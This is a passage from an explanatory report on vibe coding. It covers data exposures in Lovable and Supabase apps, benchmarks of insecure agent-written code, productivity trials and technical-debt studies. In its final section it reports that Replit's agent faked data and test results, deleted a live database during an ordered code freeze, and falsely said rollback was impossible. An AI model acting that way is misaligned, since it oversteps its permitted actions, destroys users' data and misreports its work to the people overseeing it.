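| Ana, owes $2,000 | Shown | Shown | Returned | Withheld |
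| Ben, owes $14,500 | Not shown | Not shown | Returned | Withheld |
| Cleo, owes $600 | Not shown | Not shown | Returned | Withheld |

Ana sees the same page with or without the rules, because the page asks only for her row. If she logs in as Ben to make sure, she sees only Ben's debt. The stranger doesn't use the page. They take the request it sends and remove the part that limits it to one person:

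```
profiles?user_id=eq.1
profiles?select=*
```

The upper request asks for the profile whose user ID is 1, and the lower one asks for everything in the table.

To find the fault, Ana would have to send such a request herself. Palmer's technical notice, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), recommends trying this both while logged out and as one user asking for another's data. When Palmer returned to Linkable on 24 May, the rules seemed to work for logged-in users, but if he removed the part of the request that identified the user, he could read everything. He could also write to the database, and added a record for himself marked "paid" without going through Stripe. According to Palmer, a Lovable employee was maintaining the site.

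The opposite mistake is easy to notice. If Ana turns on RLS but writes no rule, the database returns no rows and her page is empty. When she tells the model, it might add a rule whose condition is `true`, which lets everyone read every row. The page works again and Ana moves on. Since manual testing reveals rules that are too strict but not rules that are too loose, a long series of prompts and tests could easily end with loose ones.

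Even a sensible rule can expose too much, because RLS applies to whole rows. If each row holds a public username and a private phone number, a rule that lets visitors read the usernames lets them read the phone numbers too. Palmer suggests putting the private details in a separate table with its own rules.

Reading the code would have helped only if the reader knew where to look. The code for Ana's page correctly requests one row, but it doesn't show whether the database would refuse a different request. Experienced programmers get the database's access rules wrong too. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, told Albergotti that giving users direct access to a database can be done safely, but that the odds of getting it right are "extremely low". He also said the conventional method is demanding. At Facebook, working out who could see what used more computing power than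 anything else.

### Lovable's reply

Palmer emailed Lovable on 21 March. Three days later the company confirmed receiving the email but, according to Palmer, it never replied to the contents. On 14 April, after the Palantir engineer's post, Palmer and Low sent Lovable a formal notice that they would publish in 45 days. On 24 April, Lovable released a new version with a security scan. The scan checked only whether a table had an access rule, so a table with the rule `true` would have passed.

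On 29 May, the fault was added to the public catalogue of known security flaws as CVE-2025-48757. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy of the entry, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10, or critical. The American copy, NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), marks the entry as disputed. Lovable objects that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own app.

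That would be a reasonable position for a company that sold tools to professional developers. But in April, Lovable had told its customers that apps built with its service were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", and that it would help keep them secure "even if you don't know anything about security". In the same series of posts, it advised a human security review for apps with sensitive data. Albergotti considers this contradiction a worse mistake than the flaw, and he is probably right. Someone who has never heard of row-level rules can't do much about them, even after agreeing to be responsible for them. When the entry came out, Lovable responded on X that it was "not yet where we want to be in terms of security".

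Treating this as a flaw in Lovable also poses a practical problem. Companies normally fix a flaw by releasing an update that customers install. These faults were in the databases of separate apps, so although a better version of Lovable would help with new apps, somebody still had to correct the rules in each old one. Palmer's notice lists no fixed version.

### How often coding agents write insecure code

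*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents for a much wider range of faults than missing access rules. Its benchmark, SusVibes, consists of 186 requests for features in real open-source projects.

To build it, they started with more than 20,000 past fixes for security faults. They kept those that were made to Python projects and came with new tests, which could detect the fault. For each fix, they went back to the version of the project just before it, when the feature worked but was insecure. One agent deleted the feature's code from that version. A second agent wrote a request that described what the feature should do but gave no security advice, since people who vibe code usually don't give any.

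Each task has two sets of tests. The functional tests check whether the feature works, and the security tests, which came with the original fix, check for the fault. The researchers accepted a task only if three versions of the project gave these results:

| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | Fail | Fail |
| Original, insecure feature | Pass | Fail |
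| Feature after the fix | Pass | Pass |

They also checked the security tests by hand and rewrote any that would have failed a secure solution just because it was written differently. The tasks are bigger than most in earlier security benchmarks, with projects averaging 236,000 lines of code and reference solutions averaging 175.

Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three harnesses: SWE-agent, OpenHands and Claude Code. Each of the 12 combinations had one attempt at each task, in which it could run its code and revise it. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the solution worked, followed by the percentage in which it worked and was also secure:

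| Harness | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 57.0 / 11.8 | 37.1 / 12.9 | 21.5 / 5.4 | 18.3 / 6.5 |
| OpenHands | 53.2 / 11.8 | 50.5 / 10.8 | 36.0 / 9.1 | 19.9 / 8.1 |
| Claude Code | 41.4 / 5.9 | 34.9 / 6.5 | 40.3 / 8.6 | 12.9 / 3.8 |

Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent produced the most working solutions, 106 out of 186. Only 22 of these were secure, so a user who accepted every solution that worked would have accepted an insecure one about 79 percent of the time:

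(106 − 22) / 106 ≈ 0.79

In one task, the agent had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a toolkit for building websites. When an account has no usable password, the secure version runs a fake check so that the reply takes about as long as usual. The agent's version skipped the check and replied at once, so an attacker could time the replies to work out which usernames exist and then target those people. The agent's code passed the functional tests, and nobody logging in by hand would notice the small difference in timing.

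### Whether hints help

The prompts in these tests already included a general reminder to consider security. Zhao and colleagues then tried two stronger hints with Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent. In one version, the agent first chose the likely weaknesses from a list of all the types in the benchmark, then wrote the code with those in mind. In the other, the prompt named the type of weakness the task was designed to test.

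| Prompt | Solution worked | Worked and was secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent chooses likely weaknesses first | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Prompt names the actual weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Naming the weakness for the agent raised the number of secure solutions from 22 to 28 out of 186, but someone vibe coding a login page could rarely give such a specific hint. When the agent made its own list, it chose about seven types of weakness per task and still often missed the right one.

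Both hints helped the agent avoid the faults, but they also broke some solutions that had been working and secure. Zhao and colleagues suspect that an agent focusing on security may neglect other requirements.

These results suggest that delegating the work to agents won't solve the problem. The agents planned the work, ran the code and revised it, but most of their working solutions were still insecure. As in the login example, more testing helps only if a test checks for the fault, and someone has to think of the attack before writing that test.

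The agents also had a large existing project to learn from, whereas a Lovable customer usually starts from nothing. Tests on complete websites gave similar results. Holmes and McLaughlin report in *Anthropic and OpenAI's Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws* that the security startup Tenzai tried agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor, Devin and Replit, whose employees had exposed the problem at Lovable. An attacker could make the resulting sites leak sensitive data or send money.

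The best current models would probably do better, since the newest model in the SusVibes results, Gemini 3 Pro, dates from November 2025 and agents have improved a great deal since then. But security doesn't automatically improve with other abilities. In SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet on the tasks that all four models solved, 30.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 21.4 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's, averaged over the three harnesses. This comparison rests on few tasks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro never solved more than 37 in any harness. It is weak evidence that newer models are getting worse at security, but a good reason to test their security separately.

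### People write insecure code too

People often respond to findings like these by pointing out that human programmers also make security mistakes. SusVibes is good evidence for this, because a person wrote the original insecure version of each of its 186 features. Under the benchmark's scoring, those versions would get 100 percent for working and 0 percent for being both working and secure.

The researchers chose these features because people had got them wrong, and left out the ones that people got right the first time, so that zero isn't a fair measure of human ability. For the same reason, the 79 percent doesn't apply to everything an agent writes, since most changes to a sidebar, for example, don't affect security.

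The closest comparison of AI-written and human-written code is an analysis of 470 pull requests, which are changes that developers submit to a project for approval. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that the AI-written code had flaws at 2.74 times the rate of the human-written code. As with GitGuardian's figure for leaked secrets, some of the difference may come from who uses AI and for what kind of work. A proper comparison would give programmers and agents the same requests and run the same tests on their code, which Zhao and colleagues didn't do.

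Even if agents and professionals made security mistakes equally often, Lovable's customers would still have a problem, because a beginner working alone lacks the colleagues and procedures that can catch a professional team's mistakes before release. Vibe coding is a clear gain for someone like the journalism student in Van Bokhorst and Suilen's sessions, who would otherwise have had no tool. An app that collects other people's passport numbers is different, because without the app there would have been no data to leak, and the people whose numbers leak had no say in how it was built.

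Albergotti notes that hackers now use automated tools to search the internet for easy targets, so they can find even little-known apps. Stamos contrasts this with the 1990s, when attackers and defenders were learning at the same time.

### Exposures in 2026

By early 2026, Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote, had exposed much more than email addresses. Its founder said that he hadn't written a line of its code. According to *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026), the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's entire Supabase database. It held 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in, 35,000 email addresses and many private messages. With those tokens, a stranger could have posted as any agent on the site.

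An app for setting exams and managing grades had a similar problem that February. Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable* describes a researcher's report that the app exposed the data of more than 18,000 users and let people who weren't logged in change grades and delete accounts.

The best-documented exposure of the year came in November, when the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field and the newspaper *Handelsblatt* published a much larger version of Palmer and Low's scan. According to KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026), the researchers found Lovable projects in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and checked the ones that used Supabase:

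| What Crissy Field counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Lovable projects in the archive | 159,041 |
| Projects with a Supabase database | 34,545 |
| Sites that sent database records to a visitor who hadn't logged in | 24,664 |
| Sites whose records included email addresses | 7,403 |

The figure of 24,664 is less alarming than it looks, because many sites are supposed to send records to visitors. A shop, for example, has to show its products to people who haven't logged in. Email addresses, which are more worrying, turned up in about 21 percent of the projects with a Supabase database. Some of those were public contact addresses or test data, so 21 percent isn't the share of apps with a leak. It also doesn't show that the problem has doubled since 2025, because Palmer and Low selected their apps differently and counted something else.

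One forum exposed more than 80,000 profiles and 200,000 chat messages. The researchers also found over 1,000 records with passport numbers, as well as 280,000 emails that one company had sent to its customers. They didn't download whole databases, so the collections may be larger. Crissy Field sells security checks, which gives it an interest in alarming results, but according to KIberblick, the report itself points out the harmless email addresses and the unrepresentative sample. Lovable replied that the whole industry has this problem.

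It may be right about that. Loupia (2026), in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, reports that UpGuard, another security company, could read 16,326 Supabase databases without logging in. UpGuard blamed apps built by coding agents. But as Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps* describes the method, UpGuard checked about 300,000 websites that use Supabase, however people had built them. Roughly 5 percent were open, and 3 percent held personal data:

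16,326 / 300,000 ≈ 5.4 percent

9,104 / 300,000 ≈ 3.0 percent

Without knowing which of these sites were vibe-coded, it's impossible to tell from these figures whether vibe coding makes an open database more likely.

An app can also expose data because it has no login, even if its access rules contain no mistakes. Red Access, an Israeli security company, looked for such apps in May 2026. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the company found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, and that about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, which draws on *WIRED*'s report of the same research, reports instead that 5,000 apps had practically no access control and that close to 2,000 of those appeared to expose private data. The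 lower figure seems safer to use. Red Access blamed privacy settings that made apps public unless the user changed them. An employee building an internal tool might not think to check for such a setting.

Percentages from security companies also depend heavily on what they count as a flaw. Half of the 6,185 flaws reported in Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) were low severity or informational. The scan found at least one critical flaw in 173 of the apps, or 16 percent. That figure is more useful than the 98 percent in the title, which suggests that almost every such app is dangerous.

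In 2026, a fault in Lovable itself also left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days, according to The Next Web. Customers couldn't have prevented it by writing better rules.

### What the platforms check by default

Lovable now runs a quick scan whenever a customer publishes an app. According to KIberblick, it looks for missing access rules, among other things. A more thorough scan runs only if the customer starts it. Lovable warns that neither scan guarantees security, and still states in its documentation that customers are responsible for making their app secure enough for its purpose. People who don't know what a row-level rule is may well take a clean result from the quick scan as proof that the app is safe.

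Supabase made a bigger change in 2025. According to Palmer's notice, it turned on RLS automatically for tables that people created by clicking through its table editor, but not for tables created with database commands. Models create tables with commands, so the safer default mostly protected people who weren't vibe coding. The Next Web reports that Bolt, the service Lawson's wife used for her travel app, also ships with RLS off.

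Since 30 May 2026, Supabase has been introducing a default for new projects that keeps browsers from reaching a new table until the developer explicitly allows it. Supabase's *Breaking change tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026) sets 30 October as the date for extending this default to new tables in existing projects. If Ana's model leaves out the permission, her account page will fail the first time she opens it, much as a login built with PyJWT fails without its list of algorithms.

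The permission makes the table reachable, but the row rules must still limit what each person can read. If a model responded to the error by granting access and adding a rule with the condition `true`, Ana's page would work, but strangers could read the whole table. Tables created before the change keep their old access, so an app that exposed its users' data in 2025 will keep exposing it until its owner corrects the rules or takes the app offline.

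## Speed and maintenance in a randomised trial and in open-source projects

Badly built code harms users when it exposes an app's database, and it also takes up the time of the people who have to keep changing it. Speed is the main attraction of prompting, so it matters whether people save more time while writing code than they lose later. A randomised trial in 2025 found that experienced programmers weren't saving time even while writing, although they believed they were.

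### A trial with experienced developers

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, ran the trial between February and June 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report that 16 developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects for $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on these projects for five years and made 1,500 commits. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for accepting new code.

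The developers listed bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI on it. This order matters because AI can change what people count as a task, and someone who splits one job into three appears to get more done.

When the coin toss allowed AI, the developers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked on each task, including any changes that a reviewer asked for. The researchers then calculated:

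change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI. The margin of error runs from 2 to 39 percent, so the trial is good evidence of a slowdown but not of its exact size. The raw averages differed by 34 percent, but the researchers adjusted for difficulty because the developers' own predictions suggested that the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder.

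Before the trial, the developers expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20 percent. The researchers also asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result, and they were further off. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the figures work out like this:

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
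| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their predictions for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, whether or not they could use AI. But they were wrong about how AI would affect their times. The developers also timed themselves, which is a weakness of the trial, though people who think AI is helping them seem unlikely to exaggerate how long they took with it.

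The developers in the trial read the code that the AI wrote. Most reported making major changes to clean it up, and another developer typically reviewed the result before it went into the project. The trial therefore measures co-piloting with code review, not strict vibe coding. Someone who accepted every change unread would have skipped some of the work that made using AI slow, but probably couldn't have got the code into these projects.

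### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and used the 84 hours with the most reliable data. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9 percent of their time, and waiting took 4 percent. They were also idle slightly more often.

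They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose a change takes ten minutes by hand, while prompting, waiting and checking the answer takes five. A good answer saves five minutes. A bad one wastes five, and the developer still has to write the code. If 44 percent of the answers are good, the average time is

5 + 0.56 × 10 = 10.6 minutes

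which is slightly worse than not using AI. If 80 percent are good, the average is

5 + 0.20 × 10 = 7 minutes

and AI saves almost a third of the time. With these numbers, the developer breaks even when half the answers are good, so a moderate improvement in the model can turn a loss into a clear gain.

The researchers considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Two were the AI's unreliability and the developers' optimism, since people who think a tool is saving them time will keep using it when it isn't. The other three were the projects' size and age, the developers' existing familiarity with them, and the AI's lack of project knowledge that nobody had written down. Developers slowed down more on the tasks they were most familiar with. Becker and colleagues describe this analysis as speculative because 246 tasks are too few to test many explanations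 separately.

The researchers found evidence against some of the objections. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still slowed down by 24 percent, so an unfamiliar editor didn't cause the slowdown. The evidence on other explanations was mixed. Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before, but these developers slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted a slower method because it was easier.

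According to the paper, its results are consistent with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. MenuGen was a small new project in unfamiliar code, as are most vibe-coded projects. An earlier trial at Google fits this. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and found that those with AI finished about 21 percent sooner, though with a wide margin of error. The researchers had set the task, so the engineers weren't choosing work from a project they had spent years on.

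One of METR's participants wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. He hadn't submitted tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, or large open-ended new projects, where AI might have helped more. He could believe that AI had slowed him down a few months earlier, but found this much harder to believe of the newer models. He thought that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake.

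### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the estimates in February:

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

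Both new estimates show a saving, but neither rules out zero. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks because the coin toss might prevent them from using AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

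Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take an hour each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without it and two with it. Together, the ten tasks take 29 hours without AI and 11 with it, a saving of 62 percent. If the developer submits only the nine short tasks, the measured saving is zero.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Task times were also hard to measure, because developers who delegated a task to an agent often worked on something else while they waited.

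METR concludes that AI was probably speeding up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis posted on a forum, puts METR's overall estimate at a 6 percent speedup, or 20 percent under assumptions chosen to favour a high figure. For future trials, METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or going back to assigning tasks instead of letting participants choose them.

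The 19 percent slowdown is therefore a result about the tools of early 2025, and it is very weak evidence about Claude Fable 5.2 or other current models. The gap between the developers' perceived and actual speed is harder to dismiss, because a better model doesn't necessarily make people better at judging how much it helps them.

METR has since surveyed 349 technical workers, and it published the results in May (METR, 2026). The typical respondent said that AI made them three times as fast and their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes some tasks so quick that people do things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even if the dashboard isn't very useful.

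METR doubts even the lower figures. It looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Respondents thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown, though the trial studied different people and measured time rather than value. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so those who did were unusually interested in the subject, or at least unusually willing to answer. I wouldn't be surprised if AI makes many of them faster, but the survey can't show by how much.

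### Projects that adopted Cursor

The METR trials timed individual tasks. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed whole projects for months after they started using Cursor. The researchers searched GitHub for a settings file that tells Cursor how to behave in a project, and took the date the file first appeared as the date of adoption. They found 806 open-source projects, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. These projects were much smaller than those in the METR trials, and half had three contributors or fewer.

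A project that starts using Cursor may be growing quickly anyway, so a simple comparison of before and after would be misleading. He and colleagues matched these projects with 1,380 others that never adopted Cursor, used the same main programming language, and had a similar pattern of activity over the previous six months. They then compared the changes in the two groups. If a measure rises by 30 percent in the Cursor projects and by 10 percent in the matched ones, the estimated effect is

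1.30 / 1.10 − 1 ≈ 18 percent

This method, called difference-in-differences, works if the two groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor. The researchers found no sign that the groups were diverging before adoption, but they couldn't match the projects on factors such as developer skill.

In the first month, Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. Commits rose by 55 percent in the first month and 14 percent in the second. After two months the gain was gone. Warnings and complexity went up too, and stayed up. These are the averages over the whole period after adoption:

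| Measure | Estimated effect of Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (not statistically significant) |
| Lines added | +29% |
| Warnings | +30% |
| Complexity | +42% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (not statistically significant) |

The warnings come from static analysis, in which a program checks code for likely faults without running it. Some of the warnings are false alarms. The complexity score estimates how hard the code is for a person to follow. It goes up with every branch or loop, and by more when one is inside another.

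Lines added are a poor measure of useful work. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47 percent more lines for each hour of work they had predicted, even though they took longer to finish. By He and colleagues' measure, this would have looked like a gain. The first-month surge in the Cursor projects may therefore overstate how much more the developers got done.

### How shortcuts slow later work

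The padding value that a model copied into nine files is a simple case of technical debt. Suppose it takes half an hour to replace the nine copies with one, and that each later change to the padding takes ten minutes longer while the copies remain. After three changes, the extra work equals the half hour saved by leaving the copies in place, and after 20 it reaches 200 minutes. Complicated code also adds work later, but it slows down every change in that part of the program, because someone has to understand the code before they can change it safely.

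He and colleagues found that when a project's warnings or complexity rose, its developers added fewer lines of code the following month, even after allowing for the project's size and its use of Cursor. They suggest a cycle in which Cursor helps people write more code, the extra code brings more warnings and complexity, and these slow the project down.

The cycle can't be the only reason the gain disappeared. By the paper's estimates, complexity would have to increase roughly threefold, or warnings fivefold, to cancel out Cursor's effect on output. Complexity actually rose by 42 percent and warnings by 30 percent. The researchers think that many developers also tried Cursor with enthusiasm, got frustrated and stopped using it. There is some evidence for this: output was still higher in months when developers edited Cursor's settings file, a sign that they were still using it. Warnings and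 complexity also rose more in those months.

Most of the rise in warnings came from there being more code, so it doesn't show that Cursor wrote worse code line for line. Once the researchers adjusted for size, Cursor projects had no more warnings than others growing at the same pace. Complexity was still about 9 percent higher, which is better evidence that the code itself was different.

### When another developer takes over

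In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested maintenance more directly by having developers change code that someone else had written. In late 2024 and early 2025, 151 people, nearly all of them professional developers, took part in a two-phase experiment. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java web app for finding recipes, some with AI and some without. In the second, 75 new developers each received one of the resulting programs at random and had to extend it without AI.

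| Second developer's result | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Code quality score, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Share of lines covered by tests (median) | 70% | 70% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The second developers were 37 minutes faster with code from AI users, but the margin of error runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The researchers wanted 128 people for this phase but got 75, enough to detect only large effects. About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates. The experiment is decent evidence that AI didn't make the code far harder to extend, but it can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

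The trial randomised only which program each second developer received. The first developers used AI or not according to their habits and preferences, so the experiment compares code by people who like working with AI with code by people who mostly don't. The AI users included more beginners in Java, which should have lowered the quality of their code. The researchers tried to correct for this, and found a small improvement in code quality when the first developer was a habitual AI user. The quality score is a product of CodeScene, which employs the paper's lead author.

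AI users finished the first task 31 percent sooner. They had chosen to use AI, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between them and the participants who didn't. It is still another sign that AI helps more in unfamiliar code, since many participants hadn't used Java for years and several said that AI helped them get started.

### Why both results can be right

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* found that projects built up technical debt after adopting Cursor, while *Echoes of AI* found no clear sign that AI-assisted code was harder to maintain. In the first study, He and colleagues used a program to score the code; in the second, Borg and colleagues timed people changing it. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a research review, notes that studies usually take the first approach and infer how maintainable code is from its properties. A high complexity score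 is a reason to expect that changing the code will be slow, but it doesn't measure how long the changes take.

The amount of code matters even more. Suppose all code, whoever writes it, gets 20 warnings per 1,000 lines. A project that adds 10,000 lines in a year gets 200 new warnings. If AI helps it add 30,000 lines, it gets 600, even though the code is no worse. In the recipe experiment, everyone added the same feature to a program of about 2,500 lines, and the next person changed it only once, so debt had no time to build up.

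The typical AI user added 123 lines, compared with 166 for the typical developer without AI. But four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody without AI added more than 660. One of the four added 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a large library for the app's appearance. Borg and colleagues consider this kind of growth a serious risk, even if each file is easy to read.

The experiment was also too small to detect an effect the size of the 9 percent rise in complexity. If that rise made the second developer 9 percent slower, the task would take about 16 minutes longer, well within the margin of error. The code shows a possible sign of the same problem. The second developers made an already complicated function worse in 55 percent of the programs from AI users, compared with 31 percent of the others. They also removed more of these functions from the AI users' programs,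 so the overall quality scores were nearly equal.

Finally, the studies differed in their participants. Borg's were mostly experienced professionals working alone on a test task, and they had reason to tidy up their code. The Cursor projects had all kinds of contributors, and nobody knows how carefully they read the code Cursor generated. Neither study isolates strict vibe coding. He et al. also point out that complexity scores were designed for code that people write and read, and may not suit code that only agents work on.

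### Maintenance in 2026

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,600 commits that AI tools had made or helped to make in 6,299 GitHub projects. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit to separate new problems from existing ones. They found 484,366 new problems, and 22.7 percent of those they tracked were still in the latest version of the project.

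Most of these problems were minor, and about 89 percent were "code smells", meaning code that works but is awkward to read or change. Others would break the program. In Intel's software for its depth cameras, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, so the program failed when it reached that line. The mistake stayed in the code for more than three weeks.

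Only 7.5 to 14.8 percent of commits, depending on the tool, introduced any problems, and those commits averaged more than ten each. Liu and colleagues looked only at AI commits, so their figures don't show whether people introduce fewer problems. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), a published study plan with no results yet, proposes to compare agents with people by having agents fix old problems that people have already fixed.

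Sawada, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, compared 508 files that agents had created in 100 popular projects with 508 that people had created in the same projects at around the same time. Developers changed the agents' files about half as often in the first month, the opposite of what would be expected if agents wrote worse code. The gap then narrowed. Bug fixes made up 12 percent of the later changes to the agents' files and 17 percent of those to the human-written files.

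This is evidence against the idea that AI-written code always needs more upkeep, but there are other possible explanations. Sawada and colleagues suggest that developers may avoid files they find hard to understand, or that some of the files are hardly used. The projects had also accepted these files, so the worst code may already have been rejected. People made 83 percent of the later changes to the agents' files. Someone who can't read the code can't do that maintenance and has to ask an agent for every repair.

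Two further studies used He's method on coding agents. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, separated projects in which an agent was the first visible AI tool from projects that had already used an AI editor such as Cursor:

| Estimated effect of adopting an agent | Agent was the first AI tool | Project already used an AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
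| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

Projects that were new to AI had a lasting increase in output, unlike the Cursor projects in the earlier study. Projects that had already used AI increased in complexity, with almost no extra output. But their complexity was already unusually high two months before they adopted the agent, so the agent probably didn't cause all of the increase. Most of these projects adopted agents in the spring and summer of 2025, before the release of the models that made agents reliable enough for daily use.

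Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, re-examined the same projects to see whether it mattered if the team had written instructions for its AI tools, such as coding rules or a description of how the program is organised. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, complexity rose by 53 percent in those without instructions and 27 percent in those with them. The increase in warnings was 1.7 times as large in projects without instructions. Output increased in both groups.

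The study can't show that a few pages of project notes like these halved the damage, because teams that write instructions for an agent are probably more careful in other ways and may also use better models, as the researchers acknowledge. Many teams also don't seem to maintain the instructions. In a separate sample of company projects, 74 percent of these files never changed after being added.

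## Replit and the deleted database

A coding agent with access to live data can do serious damage in seconds, whereas technical debt builds up over months. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building with prompts, although he had told it not to change anything. Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people whose companies sell software by subscription. He recovered the data, although the agent had reported that this was impossible.

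### Nine days of prompting

Lemkin wanted to take a commercial-grade app from idea to release entirely inside Replit, without a developer. In a post for SaaStr, he reported spending $607.70 in three and a half days on top of his $25 monthly subscription. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes *Fast Company*'s description of the app as a front end for a database of business contacts.

He also posted about the project on X. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, the project went seriously wrong on 17 July, the eighth day. Lemkin complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and had misreported a test. He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the entire database during the freeze. The database held records on 1,206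 executives and 1,196 companies.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had made "a catastrophic error in judgment", had panicked and had run database commands without permission. Gil adds in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that a database that looked empty had supposedly set off the panic. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the database because it had destroyed all earlier versions. In another post that day, which LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the rollback had worked after all.

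He could have found this out from Replit's introductory documentation, which, as The Stack points out, already stated that a rollback reverses database changes. Neon, which hosted Replit's databases, had explained the mechanism before the incident. It keeps a history of each database for a set period, so Replit can retrieve the database as it stood at any moment in that period.

### What Replit confirmed

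On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by NDTV that the agent had deleted data from the production (live) database, and wrote that this "should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Replit later acknowledged, in an announcement quoted by PulseAugur, that until then its apps had used a single database for both development and live customer data.

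Most of the other details come from Lemkin, including the freeze, the fake data, and the eleven warnings in capital letters mentioned in SaaStr's own account. The agent's confession comes from images he posted, which TechTarget calls "what appeared to be screenshots". Even the record counts come from the agent's messages, according to Tom's Hardware.

The confession is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the database, because a model asked to explain a disaster will write a plausible explanation, and "I panicked" is what a person might say. An empty query result may well have prompted the commands, but confirming that would require a log of what the agent ran.

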